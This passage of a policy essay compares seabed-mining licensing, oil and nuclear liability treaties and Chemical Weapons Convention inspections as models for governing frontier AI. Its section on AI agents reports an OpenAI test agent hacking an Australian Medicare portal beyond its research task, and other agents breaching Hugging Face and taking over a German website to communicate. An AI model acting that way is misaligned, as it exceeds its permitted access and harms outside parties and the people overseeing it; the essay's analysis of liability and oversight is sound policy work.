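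The environmental duties may be easier to establish. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary law obliges the United States to prevent serious pollution and assess the impact of mining before it starts, whether or not it has the right to license the mine. Clouds of sediment from an American site could also drift into areas that the Authority has assigned to other companies.

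### The Authority investigates, and its contractor sues

The Authority has no power over TMC USA, but it has contracts with NORI and TOML. In July 2025 its Council asked the expert commission to look for contractors that might be breaking their contracts, including by helping others to mine outside the convention. AFP called this a "veiled warning" to The Metals Company (Bottollier-Depois (2025), in *Deep sea mining firm TMC gets veiled warning from global body*).

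The Chamber's later order in ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) shows that the investigation has been slow. When the Authority questioned all 21 contractors in January 2026, each replied that nothing had put it at risk of a breach. NORI gave this answer less than three weeks after TMC USA filed its enlarged application, and could do so because NORI itself had not applied for anything in Washington.

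In March the commission asked NORI whether it had helped anyone to take minerals outside the convention, for instance by sharing its exploration data. NORI asked what legal basis the commission had for asking. The commission's chair replied that she could not answer because the commission was not in session. In June NORI and TOML sued the Authority before the Chamber. This was the first time anyone had brought the Chamber a dispute rather than a request for advice.

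NORI wanted the Chamber to suspend the investigation, but the judges did not do so. On 18 July they unanimously ordered the Authority to observe due process, explain its questions and procedure, and give NORI reasonable time to answer, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). They found only that NORI's claimed right to fair treatment was plausible, and did not decide whether the Authority had violated that right.

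The convention bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion, but the judges took the case because they regarded due process as a separate matter. An AI treaty could divide the work in the same way, with judges deciding whether a developer had a fair hearing and the expert body deciding whether its model is dangerous. Investment tribunals have no such limit and can examine whether the measure itself was arbitrary or disproportionate.

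The Chamber also noted that a contractor acquires no independent title to the minerals and has rights only within the Part XI system. NORI could still go to court to protect those rights. States that want to keep control of a licence can therefore give a company a right that it can enforce but does not own outright.

Within days the Council extended NORI's contract, which would have expired on 22 July. It found that NORI had met all the criteria for renewal, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). It also reaffirmed the importance of the investigation. Greenpeace's Louisa Casson called the extension a "dangerous precedent". The Council had some reason to keep the renewal separate from the investigation, since refusing renewal over an unproven breach would have invited another claim.

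The contract still seems to matter to the company. NORI pressed for the extension even while its sister company was applying for an American permit. That permit would exclude other American firms from the site, but only the Authority can keep out companies from the convention's 172 parties. The threat of losing the contract therefore gives the Authority some influence, as long as it is willing to carry out the threat.

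The sponsoring states, Nauru and Tonga, continue to work with the company. Nauru revised its sponsorship agreement with NORI on 29 May 2025, a month after the American application. Greenpeace regards the revision as evidence that NORI was preparing to accommodate mining outside the convention. Nauru also sent its vice-president to speak at the hearing in Hamburg, after the Authority had tried to have its invitation withdrawn. Tonga has signed an updated agreement with the company. Both states hope to earn money from mining. The 2011 opinion gives them duties as sponsors, but neither has authority over the Canadian parent or TMC USA.

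As of November 2026, NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify TMC USA's application. Certification is not a permit, and PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that an environmental review and another round of public comments would follow. TMC USA expected the process to end by early 2027. Conservation groups sued NOAA in September over its certification of what appears to be a separate TMC USA application, for exploration only. They complained that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

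Global Times' *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race* reported before the Authority's July assembly that its members were also considering asking the Chamber for an opinion on mining by non-parties. They seem not to have done so. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) cites WWF's complaint that the assembly's only significant decision, apart from the budget, was to give mining companies provisional observer status.

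Parties to the convention can also put pressure on the company through its suppliers. Greenpeace reports that Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore firm, has agreed to provide TMC USA's mining technology. Switzerland and the Netherlands are parties and could forbid Allseas to take part. An AI developer in a country that hasn't joined an AI treaty might face similar pressure, because it would still need chips and machines from companies in other countries.

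### A licence for a training run

A large training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model, could go through similar steps. The developer's home state would sponsor it, and an international AI body would license the run.

| | Seabed mining | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| When a company needs a licence | Before exploring or mining the Area | Before training above an agreed amount of compute |
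| Sponsor | Usually the state where the company has its seat | The developer's home state and the state where the data centre stands |
| What the company gets | Exclusive use of an area | Permission to train, and access to the parties' markets |
| What it owes | Reports, environmental studies, fees | Reports, outside testing, security for the weights, fees |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension or loss of the contract | Fines, a pause in training or a ban on release |
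| Where disputes go | Seabed Disputes Chamber | A tribunal open to the developer and the AI body |

The licence would have to bind the developer's whole corporate group. Otherwise a company could license one run through a compliant subsidiary and carry out another through an affiliate outside the treaty, much as The Metals Company has tried to use two systems at once. Two sponsors would also make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient one.

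The AI body would need to work much faster than the Authority. The Council ordered its investigation in July 2025, and the commission sent NORI its questions eight months later. A developer could finish training a model in that time. The body would need permanent staff and the power to stop a training run before a court heard the case, just as the Authority can suspend operations in an environmental emergency. The developer could then challenge the order and receive compensation if the body had acted unlawfully.

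Exclusivity does not carry over to frontier AI, because two developers can train similar models at the same time without interfering with each other. Governments could grant one company a monopoly on frontier training, but this would concentrate power that many of them already consider excessive. A more useful right would guarantee developers that a model that passed the agreed tests could be sold in every member country, and that they would get a fair hearing before anyone withdrew it. Anthropic might have valued such a guarantee in June 2026, although the United States would have had to accept limits on its emergency orders.

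The analogy is weakest on territory. No state owns the deep seabed, so the parties could let the Authority control access to it without giving up land or existing mines. A data centre in Texas is on US territory, and its operator needs no foreign permission to use it. An international licence would restrict what the operator can already do and give it nothing in return, unless other governments required the licence for selling in their markets.

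Enforcement would also be easier, because a government can shut down a data centre on its own territory much more easily than it can stop a mining ship in the middle of the Pacific. But an AI treaty would depend more on the United States than Part XI does. The Authority governs seabed mining by companies from most of the world without American membership, whereas most frontier developers are American. For more than thirty years, the United States has declined to let an international body license mining on a seabed it does not own. It would need a much stronger reason to accept such licences for data centres in Texas, and the most likely reason is that China would accept them too.

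## Oil spills and nuclear accidents: capped liability in return for certain payment

A seabed mining company may own too little to pay for the damage it does, and a sponsoring state that took reasonable care owes nothing. Treaties on oil tankers and nuclear plants narrow a similar gap by requiring the shipowner or plant operator to carry insurance and pay for an accident even if it was not at fault. In return, the treaties cap what it owes and protect it from other claims over the same accident.

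### The tanker owner's bargain

In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off the Isles of Scilly and lost 119,000 tonnes of oil, according to *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* by ITOPF, a shipowner-funded spill-response body. Two years later governments adopted a Civil Liability Convention for oil pollution, which they revised in 1992. The revised convention had 145 parties by March 2025, according to the *Explanatory Note* (2025) by the IOPC Funds, the organisation that runs two compensation funds for oil spills.

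Article III of the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, reproduced in the IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), makes a ship's registered owner liable for pollution damage without proof of fault. The owner escapes liability only by proving that the cause was war, an exceptional natural disaster, sabotage by an outsider, or a government's failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids. Claimants can recover lost income, clean-up costs and the cost of measures that prevented a spill. For harm to the environment itself, they can recover only the reasonable cost of restoring it.

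The convention channels liability to the ship's owner. Nobody may sue the crew, pilot, charterer, ship's manager or salvors unless that person caused the damage on purpose or recklessly. The owner can still try to recover its losses from others.

To use the ceiling, the owner must deposit the full amount, or a guarantee for it, with a court in a country where claimants can sue. Claimants share the deposit in proportion to their losses. Courts in every country that is party to the treaty must then release any of the owner's ships or other property that claimants have seized over the spill. The same courts enforce the owner's right to the ceiling and its duty to pay, and few treaties match a company's rights and duties so closely.

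### The limit for one tanker

The ceiling depends on the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. The convention sets amounts in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit whose value the IMF (2026) calculates from the dollar, euro, yen, pound and Chinese yuan. One SDR was worth $1.3287 on 31 March 2025.

The owner of a ship of up to 5,000 tons owes at most SDR 4.51 million. Each further ton adds SDR 631, up to a maximum of SDR 89.77 million for the largest ships. For a tanker of 100,000 tons, the calculation is:

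4,510,000 + (95,000 × 631) = SDR 64,455,000, or about $85.6 million.

If the damage exceeds that amount, or the owner is exempt or can't pay, victims can claim from the 1992 Fund. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year finance it. States can also join a Supplementary Fund, which oil receivers finance in a similar way.

| Layer | Who pays | Total available, including the layers above |
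|---|---|---|
| Civil Liability Convention | Shipowner or its insurer | SDR 64.5 million ($86 million) |
| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers | SDR 203 million ($270 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in its member states | SDR 750 million ($997 million) |

Oil receivers pay the 1992 Fund directly, and their governments don't have to pay on their behalf. The levies for 2024 came to £63 million, or about four pence per tonne of oil. The Supplementary Fund put more of the cost of large spills on the oil industry, so shipowners voluntarily agreed to reimburse half of that fund's payouts.

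### When an owner loses the ceiling

An owner loses the cap on its liability only if it personally caused the damage, either intentionally or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result. The insurer can rely on the cap even if the owner can't.

The tanker Prestige tested these rules when it broke up off north-western Spain in November 2002 and lost 63,000 tonnes of oil. In January 2016 Spain's Supreme Court convicted the master of harming the environment and denied the owner the convention's ceiling on liability, as the IOPC Funds (2016) reported. It also held the insurer liable up to the $1 billion limit of its policy, far above that ceiling.

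The Spanish courts eventually put the damage at €1.573 billion, according to Consorseguros. Under the limits that applied in 2002, the owner and the 1992 Fund together owed at most SDR 135 million, roughly a tenth of the damage. The court kept the Fund's share within its ceiling, according to InforMEA. Spain has struggled to collect the rest. In October 2023 an English court refused to enforce a Spanish order for €855 million against the London-based insurer.

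Governments created the Supplementary Fund six months after the Prestige sank, but even that fund's limit would not have covered the whole loss. The Spanish case suggests that victims can expect years of litigation over losses above a compensation ceiling, with no certainty of payment.

### Certificates in port

A tanker that carries more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance up to its liability ceiling. A government checks the policy and issues a certificate, which the ship carries. Claimants can sue the insurer directly, and the insurer can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner is bankrupt. It can refuse if the owner caused the spill by wilful misconduct, but claimants can then turn to the 1992 Fund.

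Parties must not let ships that fly their flags trade without a certificate. They must also ensure that every tanker the treaty covers has insurance when it uses their ports, wherever it is registered. An owner therefore gains little by registering a ship in a country outside the treaty, because the ship still needs insurance to use the ports of 145 countries.

The system doesn't depend on the largest economies. The United States has its own oil pollution law and attends the Funds' meetings only as an observer. China's membership in the 1992 Fund covers only Hong Kong, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

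Claimants sue in the country where the damage occurred. Courts in the other treaty countries must enforce the judgment without reopening the case, unless the claimant obtained it by fraud or the defendant had no fair chance to respond.

Port checks work less well against the "dark fleet" of tankers with hidden owners and doubtful insurance, which can pass a coast without calling at its ports. The barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago in February 2024 and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators have not established who owned it. The tug that had been towing it escaped from arrest in Angola. The 1992 Fund had nevertheless paid about TT$44 million (roughly US$6.5 million) by the end of 2025.

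### The record on spills and payments

The Funds have dealt with nearly 160 incidents since 1978 and paid about $1 billion. No spill has required the Supplementary Fund. The Funds can handle large numbers of small claims. After the Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in 2023, nearly 37,000 claimants, mostly in fishing, had received payments by the end of 2025. Some cases are much slower. Experts were still assessing claims from a 2018 spill in Rotterdam, partly because the owner's liability had first gone through the Dutch courts.

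Tankers also spill far less than they used to. ITOPF counted 358 spills of at least 7 tonnes in the 1990s, 63 in the 2010s and 43 in the first six years of the 2020s. The oil lost in such spills fell by 95% between the 1970s and the 2010s, although the volume of oil traded grew.

The liability rules probably deserve only part of the credit, because governments also required double hulls and inspected ships more strictly over the same period. Still, the figures show that owners can become much safer while their liability is capped. The oil treaties' clearest achievement is that victims get paid even when nobody can find the owner.

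### Nuclear power: the same bargain with a larger gap

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for accidents without proof of fault. The Paris Convention is mainly for western Europe, while the Vienna Convention is open worldwide. The operator must have insurance or other financial security. Victims generally can't sue anyone else, including the company that designed a faulty reactor.

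Reactor makers value protection from liability. After India passed a law in 2010 that let operators recover some of their losses from suppliers, American and French manufacturers held off building reactors there.

The Vienna Convention originally set minimum liability at only $5 million, at the 1963 value of the dollar in gold. A 1997 protocol raised the minimum to SDR 300 million, part of which may come from public money. Many Vienna parties have not joined the protocol. Since 2022 the revised Paris Convention has required at least €700 million from the operator. Most of its parties also belong to a supplementary convention that uses public money to raise the total to €1.5 billion.

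The accident at Fukushima in 2011 cost far more. In late 2023 the Japanese government estimated the cost at ¥23.4 trillion (roughly $160 billion), including the clean-up and dismantling the plant. Compensation alone accounted for about ¥9.2 trillion, some eighty times the Paris minimum. Japan belonged to none of the nuclear liability conventions at the time, and its law did not cap the liability of the operator, TEPCO. But TEPCO's required financial security was only ¥120 billion. The government had to provide the money to keep the company in business, and took a majority stake in it, so unlimited liability helped victims mainly because of state support.

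The United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India are outside both the Paris and Vienna conventions. By 2025, all of them except China and South Korea had joined a newer treaty with similar rules and a shared fund. Treaty members can't put pressure on countries that stay out with anything like port checks on tankers, because a nuclear plant never has to enter another country. A frontier developer that wants foreign customers is more like a tanker owner in this respect.

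### AI agents that broke into systems abroad

In 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

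OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first read the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or deleted data. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

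Other incidents were similar. In July OpenAI said that during a test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other AI agents.

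### Who could have claimed what?

Australia would have had little hope of winning a claim against the United States. OpenAI is a private company, so Australia would have had to show that the US government failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the intrusion. The government's order to Anthropic a week earlier showed that it could have acted, but it may have had no way of knowing what an agent inside OpenAI was doing. Australia would also have had no court to hear the claim, because the United States doesn't accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

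Australia could more plausibly sue OpenAI for the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the portal. It would probably have to show that OpenAI was careless, for instance by giving internet access to an agent that lacked the usual safeguards. If Australia won and OpenAI refused to pay, it might need an American court to enforce the judgment. Most American states allow their courts to enforce foreign judgments for ordinary damages, though no treaty obliges them to.

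Australia set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the broadcaster ABC, reports that government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law. Hacking offences usually require a person to have intended the access, and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The owner of the German website could also seek damages, but would have similar difficulty proving fault.

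Under a convention like the one for oil, Australia could have sued OpenAI or its insurer in an Australian court. It would have had to prove only that the agent caused the loss, and courts in the other countries in the convention would have enforced the judgment. This would matter much more to a bank that had lost its customers' money. Mottley wants developers to pay in that case, according to Berliner Zeitung. Barbados already has this kind of protection against oil spills because it belongs to both compensation funds.

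An AI convention would also need to require developers to report incidents promptly to a named authority. The oil treaties mostly don't need this rule because a coastal state can see an oil slick. But Australia didn't know about the intrusion for almost three months, and most of the evidence was in OpenAI's own logs. A developer that concealed an incident could lose its liability cap, and the time limit for claims could start when the victim learned of the harm.

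### Whom to make liable

The Medicare case is simple in one respect, because OpenAI both built and ran the agent. More often, one company develops a model and another uses it. Criminals may also misuse it. Reuters reported that AI-assisted hacking compromised the websites of more than 100 companies within weeks in autumn 2026. Victims in the United States could sue the company that created a rogue agent, the one that deployed it or the one that was breached, according to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026).

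Executives at one conference disagreed about who should pay. Steve Cahillane of Kraft Heinz wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" for those who create the models, but was unsure who should bear the cost of attacks. Amin Vahdat of Google compared the question to whether computer makers should be liable when someone uses their machines to do harm.

Vahdat's comparison fits a model that mostly does what its user asks, but it fits the Medicare agent poorly, since OpenAI had asked for research and the agent broke in on its own. Channelling claims to the developer helps in such cases because a victim can find the developer easily and the developer can fix the model. But a bank that gives an agent its passwords also controls part of the risk, and it would have less reason to be careful if it owed nothing. The developer should therefore be able to recover some of the cost from a careless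 user, as a tanker owner can from others.

Open-weight models are harder to cover, because victims may never identify who was running the model. A compensation fund could pay in such cases, as the 1992 Fund did for the Gulfstream spill. It could charge companies by the number of AI chips they own, much as the oil funds charge by the tonne. A levy would be easy to collect because a handful of companies own most of those chips, although they would object to paying for harm caused by models they didn't make.

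Parties could require a certificate of insurance from any developer that sells in their markets, even if its home state had not joined. The certificate would have to cover the developer's internal agents as well as its products, because the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere. OpenAI would have a reason to comply because it would not want to lose its Australian customers.

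### Current proposals

In the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed in 2026, policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. ABC Color reports that the aim is to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. The oil tanker treaties serve the same two aims, but for AI, governments would still have to agree on payment amounts, insurance and which courts would hear claims.

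Australia may act sooner alone. After the Medicare breach, its government made developers' responsibility for autonomous agents and tougher penalties priorities for AI legislation it hoped to pass in early 2027. A national law can make a developer liable for harm in Australia, but Australia would still need other countries' help to collect from a company that refused to pay.

The European Union has gone further for ordinary products. From 9 December 2026, its new product liability rules cover software, including AI, and people can claim for a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. The rules set no overall ceiling on liability. Only individuals can claim, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a bank or government agency could not use the rules. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

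Two scholars disagree about whether to cap AI developers' liability. Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, proposed in 2024 that frontier developers take on strict, exclusive and limited liability for catastrophic accidents, with compulsory insurance, as nuclear operators do. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued the same year for strict liability plus punitive damages, so that developers would pay in advance for risks of harm too large to compensate later.

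### Does a ceiling make developers less careful?

Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion accident by one in a thousand. On average it prevents $10 million of harm, so it is worth doing. But if the developer's liability is capped at $500 million, the test saves the developer only $500,000 on average, and a developer that considered only its liability would skip it.

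This argument is weaker for ships than it looks, because many tankers belong to companies that own little else. Such a company can't pay more than it has, however much it legally owes. A liability cap with compulsory insurance gives spill victims more than they would get otherwise, and the insurer has a reason to inspect the ship and charge more if it is unsafe.

Frontier developers are much richer than tanker owners, so a ceiling as low as the tankers' would excuse them from paying for damage they could afford to cover. Governments could instead require insurance and leave liability above it unlimited, as Germany does for nuclear operators. Developers would then want something else in return, such as access to the parties' markets and a single court for each accident. If the developers' governments would agree only to a treaty with a ceiling, the ceiling would have to rise as the developers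 grew. The oil limits have not changed since 2003, and under the convention's quicker procedure an increase enters into force three years after its adoption.

Accidents involving AI agents are harder for insurers to price than tanker spills. Insurers have decades of claims from spills, most of which are unconnected. They have little comparable experience with AI agents, and one flaw in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

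One remedy is to make the whole industry share large losses. Under American law, if the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the operator's insurance, every reactor operator must contribute, which makes about $16 billion available. Sharing losses also gives operators a reason to worry about each other's safety. An AI pool would have far fewer members, and a single accident might frighten off the investors they all depend on. Governments would probably have to cover losses beyond the pool, as Japan did after Fukushima, and could charge developers in advance for that guarantee.

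No fund could compensate for the worst harms that some researchers fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control. Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. The Medicare breach might qualify, because the measurable loss was probably small but the agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to. However, a court would have to guess how much worse the accident could have been, and a smaller accident may not happen before a catastrophe. For such dangers, governments would need to inspect models and stop the dangerous ones before they caused harm.

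## The Chemical Weapons Convention: international inspection of private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997 and has 193 parties. Under it, international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, already enter private chemical plants to look for dangers before they cause harm. The convention binds companies only through their home states, whose laws must require them to report to the government and let the inspectors in.

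Governments couldn't ban every ingredient of chemical weapons, because industry needs many of them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes, but also mustard gas. In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold more than 1,000 tonnes of it to Iraq, whose army used mustard gas against Iranians and Kurds. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes.

### Schedules and thresholds

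The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. According to UK government guidance (2016), the lists roughly reflect how much industry uses a chemical and how relevant it is to warfare. A fourth category covers plants that produce large amounts of other organic chemicals, because their versatile equipment could also make weapons.

| Category | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that triggers inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
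|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost any | Any declared site | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

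The schedules determine who must report. Any toxic chemical, scheduled or not, is a chemical weapon if someone uses it to poison people. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had been killed with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is on none of the schedules. The OPCW's director-general replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that the convention covers such a use whether the toxin is extracted from a frog or made in a laboratory.

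### One plant, step by step

Suppose a British company makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for an ink manufacturer. Its output exceeds the one-tonne threshold, so the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires it to report to Britain's national authority. Every party to the convention must have such an authority to deal with the OPCW. Britain's collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

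The company reports where the plant is, who owns it, how much thiodiglycol it can make, how much it made and exported, and what the chemical is for. It must also forecast the next year's output. The national authority sends the figures to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. A company that ignores the authority's request commits an offence, and anyone who knowingly gives false information can go to prison.

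At 12 tonnes, the plant is also above the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. Under the rules in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW must make its first visit within a year of the plant's first declaration. It chooses a date the company can't predict and has to give the British government only 48 hours' notice. The inspectors check that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches the declaration, and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to weapons. They can look at tanks, pipes, control equipment, waste and records, and take samples. Each inspection can last up to 96 hours, or longer if the government agrees, and the plant can be inspected at most twice a year.

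During the first visit, the inspectors usually draft an agreement on how later inspections will work. Britain and the OPCW sign it, but the company does not. If the figures are inconsistent, the inspectors take the matter up with the government. Only the British authorities, not the OPCW, can fine the company or close the plant.

The company might not see inspectors often. Nine British organisations declared Schedule 2 activities in 2025. The OPCW made three Schedule 2 inspections in Britain in 2024 and none in 2025.

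This arrangement fails wherever a state has not passed the necessary law. In November 2025, 131 parties had comprehensive laws and 62 had only partial ones or none, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). The United States joined in 1997, but Congress did not pass its law until 1998, and inspectors did not visit American commercial plants until 2000. In the meantime, European companies accepted inspections that their American competitors did not face.

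### Two hundred inspections a year

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Governments have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites, so inspectors visit about 4% of them in a year, though Schedule 2 plants get more attention than the rest. The organisation has about 500 staff, probably 100 to 150 of them inspectors. Its budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025), and the total is less than OpenAI planned to spend on compute each day.

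Even so, 32 parties were in arrears in November 2025, and the OPCW had emptied its reserve fund the month before. It plans 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but the director-general warned in March 2026 that rising costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing its 2026 plan.

No routine inspection is publicly known to have exposed a private plant that made chemical weapons. Perhaps the inspections deter companies, or perhaps hardly any company would make such weapons anyway. The record is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and routine inspections cover only declared plants.

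### Keeping trade secrets

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their formulas and customers' names. The convention therefore allows "managed access" to sensitive areas. The company can cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers, as long as the government finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions. Inspectors can also run their instruments in a mode that reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so they don't learn what else is in a sample. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements, and a government can reject individual inspectors in advance.

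A company whose secrets leak has little recourse under the convention, which exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. The 1998 American law that implements the convention offers a partial remedy by letting companies seek compensation from the US government. It also requires a warrant if a company refuses to admit inspectors, and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. The president may refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no party a right to refuse on that ground.

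### Why American chemical makers supported the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the largest American producers, helped negotiators design the inspection rules and then lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it entered into force.

The association's main argument was trade. Since 2000, parties have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another. If the United States had stayed out, its companies could no longer have traded these chemicals with members. The association estimated that up to $600 million a year in sales was at risk, though it had an interest in a high figure and the sum was small for the industry as a whole. Large companies also had other reasons to support the convention. Compliance was cheap for those that already reported to safety and environmental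 regulators, and they wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons. In 1989 Alcolac, a company in Maryland, had pleaded guilty to illegally exporting thiodiglycol that ended up in Iran.

Opponents of the convention, led by Senator Jesse Helms, argued that foreign inspectors would spy on American companies, and that the most dangerous governments would stay out or cheat. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have still not joined, but some members did cheat, as the opponents predicted.

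The companies kept their markets and got similar rules in most countries, but they got no rights they could enforce themselves. If a member wrongly blocked an American company's exports, only the US government could complain under the convention, but the companies' duties are enforceable in national courts. Under investment treaties, companies can enforce their own rights but have few enforceable duties. American producers supported the convention anyway, because staying out would have cost them more than the inspections did. A frontier developer might support an AI treaty for the same reason if its home state's absence would cut it off from customers or chips.

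### The inspection nobody has requested

The convention deals with undeclared sites by letting any party demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival and has no right to refuse, although it can manage their access. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

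Yet no challenge inspection has ever taken place, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. A government that asked for one might have to reveal its intelligence, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The accused state could also demand an inspection in return.

Governments have preferred asking each other for clarification to requesting challenge inspections. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used the convention's clarification procedure to ask Sudan about reports of chemical weapons in its civil war. The states were still discussing the matter in March 2026. OPCW staff could not investigate because they have "no authority to act on [their] own initiative" in such cases. An AI treaty could let the inspectorate itself order a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make the accusation. Many governments would be reluctant to grant that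 power, especially those with secret AI projects.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. But Bashar al-Assad's government had hidden part of its programme, and its forces kept using sarin and chlorine.

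In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare any chemical weapons it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. No member had received this penalty before, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic. The convention also let the parties take the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, but Russia, Assad's ally, had a veto there.

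After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit undeclared sites and handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. By March 2026 the OPCW had visited 20 of the more than 100 locations that may have been involved, and 19 of the 26 problems it had found in Syria's declarations remained unresolved. But when inspectors reached a base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, Syrian officials told them that the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard. In May the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found elsewhere.

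Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain its rights once the director-general reported that it had completed certain measures. In November 2025 he reported that it had not. The Executive Council nevertheless restored the rights by consensus in July 2026 (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*), citing "a significant change in circumstances". This was probably sensible, since the new government had not carried out the attacks and the OPCW needed its help. *Syria discusses addressing ousted regime's chemical weapons legacy at OPCW event* (Hadawe, 2026) reports that Syria was still discussing how to deal with Assad's chemical weapons in late November 2026.

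Syria's government hid chemical weapons for eleven years from inspectors who watched it more closely than any other member. Governments found it easier to punish companies. In 2019 an Antwerp court convicted three Belgian firms of exporting a solvent to Syria without the required licence. The solvent has many ordinary uses but can also be used to make nerve agents.

### Counting chemicals and counting compute

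Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a chemical plant or a training run is, but governments can measure a quantity that correlates with the danger. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Compute is a less stable measure than weight. A tonne of thiodiglycol yields no more mustard gas today than it did in 1997, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Three years would bring four and a half halvings, a reduction by a factor of about 22.6:

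10²⁵ ÷ 22.6 ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP

A developer could then match a model at the EU's threshold with less than a twentieth of the compute, and the presumption would no longer apply. The estimate is uncertain, and progress may slow. But if it continues, governments will have to keep lowering the threshold, which will then cover more small companies and universities.

Chemistry also changes, though more slowly than AI. The convention took effect in 1997, but its parties didn't add chemicals to its schedules until 2019, a year after Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England. Parties to an AI treaty would have to revise its threshold sooner.

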